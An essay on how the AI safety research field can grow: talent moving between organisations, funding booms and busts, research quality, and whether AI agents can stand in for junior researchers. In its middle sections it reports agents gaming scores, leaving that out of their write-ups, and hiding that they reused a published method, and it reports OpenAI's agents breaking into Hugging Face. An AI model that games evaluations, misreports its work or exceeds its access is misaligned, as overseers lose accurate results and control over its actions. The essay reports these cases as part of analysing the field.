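Suppose an organisation hires *H* people. A share *s* of them already did safety work, and newcomers fill a share *f* of the posts they leave. The field then grows by

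*H*(1 − *s* + *sf*) people.

If Resolution hired 60 people, 40 of them from elsewhere in the field, and nobody filled the 40 vacated posts, the field would grow by 20 people. If newcomers filled half of those posts, it would grow by 40. A funder who counted all 60 hires as growth would overstate it threefold in the first case.

Moving researchers between organisations can still produce better research. Resolution's founders expect their research areas to complement each other. The Timaeus researchers study how a model learns, which may show when to intervene in training, and Irving's group studies how AI systems can help supervise one another, which may show what intervention to make. If powerful AI is only a few years away, separate organisations that exchange ideas every six months will have few chances to combine such results.

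The British institute has lost its chief scientist and at least two other members of the team behind its £30 million Alignment Project. Resolution acknowledges that it may also worsen the shortage of experienced researchers, because it will recruit people who could have founded other organisations. It doesn't plan to train researchers who still need a lot of guidance. In the first example of the supervision model, growth would fall from 10% to 8.5% a year if a tenth of supervisors took jobs where they didn't supervise juniors. Resolution hopes that other organisations will create posts for younger researchers, and its grant includes a small budget for outside research.

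METR has faced similar criticism. In an online discussion, its founder Beth Barnes said that only two or three of its employees had worked full-time on technical AI safety before joining. A critic who recognised about half the staff named 14 people, including Barnes, who had been around the field for years. Barnes replied that several had been students, had worked on safety only part-time or had come from non-technical jobs, but conceded that she had overstated her original claim. Another participant agreed with Barnes that METR had not much reduced the supply of technical researchers.

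Barnes and the critic were partly counting different people. Some of the 14 came from grantmaking, including Ajeya Cotra, who left Coefficient Giving in 2025. AI safety has so few grantmakers that losing a few could delay many grants. Berger was sorry to lose Cotra and two other senior strategists, but thought it a good sign that people could now do that sort of research at organisations such as METR.

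Barnes thought Anthropic had taken far more technical researchers from other safety work, and named 30. Barnes said 21 of them had worked on safety at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and nine at universities or nonprofits, but expected about two of the names to be wrong. The list is good evidence that Anthropic's safety teams grew partly by taking researchers away from other teams, but we can't tell from it what these people would have achieved if they had stayed. Some had worked at OpenAI and might have left anyway.

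METR tracks whether it is hiring people away from other good work. If funders asked every large grantee to do the same, they could estimate the field's net growth fairly easily. They would need to know each new employee's last job, what that person would probably have done otherwise, and whether the previous employer found a replacement.

### What happens when growth stops

Fast growth can also cause trouble when it ends. The US Congress doubled the budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research, from under $14 billion in 1998 to about $27 billion in 2003, an increase of nearly 15% a year. Afterwards the budget rose more slowly than prices.

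In *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?*, Richard Freeman and John Van Reenen (2009) used this episode as a case study of the effects of a sudden increase in funding. They found that the rapid rise and the slowdown after it caused serious difficulties for researchers, especially young ones. According to NIH figures, the agency funded about 30% of research grant applications in 2003 and about 20% in 2006.

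Grants that last several years explain part of the squeeze. Suppose a funder's budget has grown at a steady rate *g* and each grant pays the same amount every year for *L* years. If the budget stops growing, the funder can replace only the grants that expire. The number of new grants falls immediately by

1 − 1/(1 + *g*)^(*L* − 1).

| Earlier growth per year | Two-year grants | Three-year grants | Four-year grants |
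|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 13% | 24% | 34% |
| 30% | 23% | 41% | 54% |
| 60% | 38% | 61% | 76% |

If a funder's budget levelled off after growing as fast as the NIH's did, it would have to cut new four-year grants by a third. AI safety has grown much faster. If the budget levelled off after growing 60% a year, a funder that gives three-year grants like Epoch AI's would have to cut new ones by 61%. People with existing grants would notice little at first, but newcomers would compete for fewer than half as many new grants as the year before.

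Private donors can avoid some of this by saving in good years, whereas the NIH depends on what Congress approves each year. A few large donors could also agree to slow down gradually. But much of their wealth depends on the value of AI companies. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how likely the leading companies are to lose something like 80% of their value or revenue within two years. A commenter on the draft relayed Claude's estimate of 10% but would have guessed higher. Chen suspects that even donors outside these companies, such as Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, have a lot of their money invested in AI.

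Another comment on the draft suggested that a crash might not matter so much, because safety funding would be less valuable if AI progress stalled. That may be right about the risk from AI, but people who had left other careers to work on safety would still lose their jobs.

Freeman and Van Reenen argued for giving more grants to young researchers, because grant holders also learn how to do research, and younger researchers have longer to use what they learn. This argument is weaker for donors who expect the most dangerous AI systems within a few years. They have reason to pay for experienced people who can contribute now. If they are wrong about the timing, the field will have neglected the people it needs later.

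### Whether the average researcher gets worse

Employers who hire quickly usually have to accept some weaker candidates. Suppose 100 researchers each produce ten units of useful research a year, and the field adds 50 people who produce four each. The total rises from 1,000 units to 1,200, while the average falls from ten to eight. The field has not absorbed the newcomers in the strict sense, but it is doing more research. If supervising each newcomer also reduces experienced colleagues' output by four units a year, the total falls back to 1,000.

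The fall in average quality is therefore a poor reason by itself to stop hiring. Funders should worry more about the harm weak work does to other people. A mediocre safety audit could persuade a company to release a dangerous model, whereas a mediocre paper that nobody reads does little damage.

Some small programmes have grown a lot without obvious harm. In 2019 the foundation gave $250,000 to the students' side project that became MATS. The programme had five fellows in its first cohort and no permanent full-time staff. It now takes around 100 fellows at a time, and most of its alumni have stayed in the field. But it grew over several years and had a growing pool of applicants to choose from. An organisation that must hire 50 senior researchers in two years has a much harder task.

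New work may also struggle to gain recognition in very large fields. Johan Chu and James Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, analysed 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. When a field published more papers in a year, citations went disproportionately to papers that were already well known, and new papers were less likely to become well known. The correlation between one year's ranking of a field's 50 most-cited papers and the next year's was about 0.25 for a field with 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 for one with 100,000, so the ranking changed much less in the larger field. Chu and Evans suggest that researchers who face too many papers rely on the ones everyone already knows.

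Technical AI safety is far from that size. If its 600 or so researchers each published two papers a year (a guess), they would produce about 1,200 a year. Even a tenfold increase would leave the field well below 100,000. However, many safety researchers publish in machine learning, which is large enough for the problem to arise. The study shows an association across fields and years, so it can't prove that size alone slows progress.

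A small field can settle on a few ideas for other reasons. Resolution's founders believe most safety research at AI companies has already narrowed to too few approaches, most of them purely experimental. To avoid the same narrowing, they plan to let several research directors choose their own subjects and staff. They have an obvious interest in describing the companies' research this way, but funders could check the claim by counting the distinct approaches each team works on.

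Nobody appears to have measured the quality of AI safety research consistently over time. Coefficient Giving's early rating of its own technical grants comes closest. The number of papers, the acceptance rate at MATS and the share of fellows who find jobs do not measure research quality.

A funder could run a better test at very little cost. It could take 50 papers at random from 2021 and 50 from 2026, remove the names and dates, and ask experienced researchers how much each one helped them understand or reduce the risk. The raters would still recognise some papers, could date others by the models they mention, and would know which of the older ideas had worked. Having papers rated in the year they appear, starting now, would avoid the problem of hindsight, but it would take several years to see a trend.

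### Depending on the companies under study

Rapid growth financed by AI fortunes could also make researchers less willing to criticise the companies that produced those fortunes. If Anthropic's founders gave the field $1.7 billion a year, they would supply about half of its philanthropic income at the 2026 level. Sarah Wolfolds, who studies nonprofits at Cornell University, says in *From Carnegie to Claude*, an agency report in The New Indian Express, that nonprofits tend to redirect their programmes towards the available money. She also said that Anthropic will control its public benefit fund and can choose how much to disclose. Unlike a private foundation, the fund doesn't have to pay out a minimum share of its assets each year.

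*Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes a bitter split between Anthropic and the safety movement that helped create it. If the split deepens, donors from Anthropic may avoid funding the company's critics, or the critics may refuse their money. Either would leave less money for campaigns and independent audits than the size of the pledge suggests.

Donors can reduce the problem by giving through grantmakers who decide independently and don't tell the donors who applied. This requires more grantmakers, who are scarce. Nonprofits can also refuse the money, as METR does, but few can raise enough elsewhere. Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, who finance most of Coefficient Giving's work, moved their stake in Anthropic to a nonprofit last year so that they would not personally profit from it. The stake can still fund more charitable work if Anthropic's shares rise, so the conflict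 of interest is smaller but remains.

Researchers who work for AI companies may also hold different views from those who don't, even if neither pressure nor money has changed anyone's mind. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Irving said that people at the companies tend to be more confident that a model trained to behave well will still behave well when it becomes far more capable. Irving and Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, already disagreed about this in 2018 or 2019, when both worked at OpenAI. Irving suspects that the doubters gradually leave and the optimists stay. If so, the doubters' views will be less well represented in a field that grows mainly inside the companies.

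Resolution chose to stay outside the AI companies so that it could pursue other approaches and speak out if it finds that the problem is too hard. But its research still requires their most capable models, which the companies may keep to themselves for long periods or share only with organisations that can afford strong security. Resolution wants to grow partly because a larger nonprofit can spread the cost of that security over more projects, though it would still need the companies' permission to use the models.

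## How AI systems that do research change the need for people

Resolution plans to rely heavily on AI in its research, and other safety organisations already use AI agents. These systems can carry out long tasks, such as writing a program and running experiments with it. If agents can do what junior researchers do now, the field will need fewer juniors, and its headcount will matter less. If agents mostly help people who already know what to study, senior researchers will get more done and become more valuable. But AI companies use the same agents to build more capable models. If agents speed up that work as much as they speed up safety research, the safety field could need more people.

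These possibilities can occur together. An employer could stop hiring junior staff, compete harder for senior staff and still have too few people to test each new model.

### Which work agents take over

The employers that MATS interviewed in late 2025 expected that within two to five years they would need fewer juniors to carry out technical work and more people who can choose research questions and direct AI systems. Experienced engineers were already getting much more out of AI tools than juniors were. They noticed and corrected badly designed code from an agent, while juniors often accepted code that someone later had to rewrite. John Teichman, who did the interviews, added that AI companies still want people who run experiments quickly, but admit that AI will largely replace those skills within a few years.

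These predictions came from only 23 interviews, but agents have since improved quickly. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, estimates how often agents complete the company's research tasks on their own. The success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

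OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. On that answer, six people with agents are worth as much as ten without them. If output is proportional to headcount, agents make each person

10 ÷ 6 ≈ 1.7 times as productive.

This is some evidence that AI can replace people, though the researchers were guessing and OpenAI sells the agents. We also don't know which four people the team would give up, though presumably not the ones who decide what to study. In its September report, OpenAI said that people still set research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* similarly reports that Claude can match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but is much worse at choosing goals.

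### What happens when agents work alone

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's test of whether agents could handle a whole research project. Epoch asked two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5, to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published. In the published technique, a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper on that technique, and each had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access.

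On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain, or 15% after accounting for how much slower its technique made training. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and their write-ups barely mentioned this or left it out, so Epoch's researchers had to check every result themselves.

Newer models that had probably seen the paper in training also failed to match it, so coming up with the idea was not the only difficulty. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the published method, but did not mention doing so in its write-up. Fable 5.1 also tried to implement the method, but gave up after several experiments failed.

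AI agents do much better when a computer can check the answer. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that in METR's original tests, the length of task that the best models could complete doubled every four months. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially in the updated tests, which include tasks that would take people far longer. METR also tested models on tasks that require more judgement. It asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

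Designing evaluations is a large part of METR's work, so this result suggests that METR can't yet fill its research vacancies with agents, although they can take over much of its programming. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a similar result at Epoch, which tried six models on tasks from its own work and found that none met its standard for employees.

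### Agents that do alignment research

Anthropic has published the clearest case of agents making progress on a safety problem. The problem was how a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one, which stands in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. Anthropic measured success by the share of the performance gap between the two models that the training closed:

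share closed = (trained student − weak teacher) ÷ (student's full ability − weak teacher).

In an invented example where the teacher scores 60 and the student could score 80 with perfect supervision, closing 23% of the gap would bring the student to 64.6, and closing 97% would bring it to 79.4.

Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers* reports that two researchers spent seven days improving four promising methods and closed 23% of the gap. Claude agents then worked for five more days, a combined 800 hours, and closed 97%. The agents' work cost about $18,000, including the training runs.

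People still chose the problem, the models and the measure of success. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* describes how nine copies of Claude each received a vague starting direction, a shared forum and access to a server that scored their results. The agents also found ways to raise their scores without solving the problem, including some the researchers had not expected. The Decoder reports that the gains vanished in production, so researchers also had to check whether a method that worked in the experiment worked outside it.

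Anthropic concluded that the main bottleneck in alignment research is moving from proposing and testing ideas to designing evaluations that agents can't cheat. In Anthropic's follow-up, *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, Claude autonomously trained models to do better on public tests of problems such as deception and flattery, but researchers had already built those tests. If test design is becoming the main bottleneck, people who can design better tests will become more valuable as agents get cheaper.

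Checking also takes up senior researchers' time, which many employers already lack. In the earlier example, a supervisor had ten hours a week and each newcomer needed five, so the supervisor could guide two. Suppose agents can do a newcomer's work, and directing and checking them takes two hours a week for each newcomer they replace. The supervisor then gets five newcomers' worth of work. If it takes eight hours, the supervisor gets only 1.25 newcomers' worth and would do better to hire people.

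AI agents therefore relieve the shortage of supervisors only if they take up less of senior researchers' time than junior researchers do. That is likely for code with good automatic tests, but much less likely for research reports like the ones Epoch received. Safety organisations could check by recording how many hours their senior staff spend supervising agents and how many they spend supervising juniors.

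### When the companies speed up too

AI is probably already speeding up the AI development that creates the risk. METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic studying this and estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be nearer 1.3 or 3 times. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up.

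Outsiders can't fully check these estimates. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The estimates also apply only to well-specified tasks.

AI has raised individual productivity much more than it has sped up overall progress, if staff are right about their own work. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, in The Indian Express, reports that people using Anthropic's best internal model thought they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. The estimate comes from interviews and informal Slack polls. If it is even roughly right, something other than the work AI speeds up must be limiting progress, such as computing power or the time people need to decide what to do next.

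Rodriguez points out that when each model helps build the next one sooner, people have less time to verify that it is safe. Suppose ten people can test each new model before the next arrives. If models improve *a* times as fast and AI makes the testers *b* times as fast, the number of people needed is

10 × *a*/*b*.

A team of ten that tests each new model would need about 13 people if development doubled in speed and testing became 1.5 times as fast. If testing also doubled in speed, ten would still be enough. This calculation applies only to work that someone must repeat for every new model. A lasting result, such as a proof that a training method is safe, would not need more people just because models arrived faster.

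Testing may speed up less than development, because agents are best at raising a score that a computer can calculate, and much of the work of making models more capable has such scores. But nobody has an answer key for whether a model is hiding its aims. Anthropic's experiments suggest that researchers can turn some safety problems into scores, but doing this well takes skilled people.

METR had hoped to check how Anthropic divides its computing power between safety and capabilities, but Anthropic dropped that part of the study midway, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Without that information, it is hard to tell whether AI helps Anthropic's safety teams as much as it helps other teams there.

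OpenAI's staffing offers some evidence that demand for people can rise even where AI agents are plentiful. The time its researchers recorded on safety and alignment grew 77% between January and September 2026, partly from new hires and partly from existing staff changing subjects. This was the largest absolute increase among its main research areas. But growth sped up after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, so the increase may be due more to the incident than to faster research.

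### Buying AI labour instead of hiring

Some donors would rather save their money and buy AI labour later than pay more people now. They would invest the money until AI systems can do research well, then spend perhaps tens of billions of dollars on computing power to run them. Will MacAskill advises holding back most donations until AI is rapidly improving AI, which would leave money for such purchases.

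The financial argument for waiting to spend is strong if investments keep growing fast and AI labour keeps getting cheaper. Suppose a donor's $1 million doubles every year while the price of AI research halves every year. After two years the donor has $4 million and each dollar buys four times as much, so the money pays for 16 times as much research as it would today.

METR has proposed a measure that could help donors decide when to switch from people to agents. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* explains that the "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which an agent and a person achieve the same improvement. Agents are the better buy only below that budget. METR tested the measure on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. It estimated that people spent about $2,500 on each 1% gain in speed. The best agent's horizon was about $3,300, compared with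 roughly $250,000 of human effort on the whole project.

METR tested only older models working alone, so the figure is probably higher now, and people working with agents might do better than either alone. The contest also has an exact score, and it would be much harder to calculate a horizon for research on whether AI systems deceive their supervisors.

AI labour can also cost a lot when it replaces nobody. OpenAI's median researcher used agents worth $2,400 a day at list prices in October. Over 250 working days, that comes to

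250 × $2,400 = $600,000,

which is more than METR's highest advertised salary. OpenAI doesn't pay list prices for its own models, and METR gets free access from several companies. But a small nonprofit that wanted to give its staff the same help could easily spend more on agents than on salaries. More money can therefore be useful even to an organisation that can't find anyone else to hire.

Critics of saving money to spend on AI labour later object that people must still choose the questions and check the answers. If the field has 100 researchers who can each direct ten agents, it can make good use of only 1,000 agents. A donor who paid for 5,000 would get a lot of extra work that nobody had time to check. Training another 100 researchers beforehand would double the useful work.

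Supporters of saving can reply that AI will eventually choose questions and check answers too. That may well happen, but donors would then depend on AI systems to judge whether AI systems are safe. Computers can check mathematical proofs, and people can inspect a sample of other results. For the rest, people need good reasons to trust the AI that does the checking, and providing those reasons is one of the main aims of safety research.

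Donors may also be unable to buy the best AI labour. When METR studied Anthropic, the company had three internal models that were better than any public model. If companies keep their strongest models to themselves for longer, a nonprofit with billions of dollars could still have worse agents than the companies it is trying to check. Supporters of the plan admit they may not be able to turn their money into computing power, or to use it well.

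### Where the next senior researchers would learn

Junior posts also train people for senior ones. Anthropic says its own staff commonly start with tasks that someone else has defined, then get more open-ended work as they gain experience. If agents take over the well-defined tasks, it is unclear how newcomers will get that experience.

Some of the informal teaching may already be disappearing. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents* reports that OpenAI's researchers now ask fewer questions on an internal help channel and that one team has closed the support sessions its staff used to run. Agents seem to answer many of those questions instead. This saves everyone time, but a newcomer who asks an experienced colleague about a bug may also learn that the experiment was a bad idea.

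In the earlier model of how the number of supervisors grows, each supervisor trained two juniors for four years, 30% of the juniors became supervisors, and 5% of supervisors left each year. That gave growth of 10% a year. If employers halve the number of junior posts, growth falls to

(1 × 0.3)/4 − 0.05 = 0.025, or 2.5% a year,

and the number of supervisors takes about 28 years to double instead of seven. If employers stop training juniors altogether, the number shrinks by 5% a year.

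Agents could also make training faster, because a junior who no longer spends weeks writing code can try more ideas and see sooner which ones were good. If that cut training from four years to two, growth would return to 10% even with half as many juniors. But the juniors in MATS's interviews often accepted bad code from AI, so working with agents doesn't by itself teach people to notice mistakes. Juniors would still need someone experienced to go over their decisions with them.

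An employer has little reason to pay to train junior researchers if an agent can do their work for less and they may leave for a competitor once trained. Donors could fund posts whose main purpose is training, and judge them by how many of the people trained later lead research. Employers suggested to MATS that fellows should practise on large shared codebases, where they would have to understand and improve other people's code. That would prepare them to check the code that agents write.

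Whether such posts are worth the money depends partly on how soon AI can lead research. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Zvi quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation from Anthropic's data, in which Claude leads the company's internal research by mid-2027 and that research is plausibly almost fully automated by the end of the year. Someone who began four years of training today would finish at the end of 2030. A donor who finds Todd's dates likely should prefer experienced people from other fields, who may need only about six months to become useful. If progress is slower and employers have stopped training juniors, the field will be short of senior researchers in 2030.
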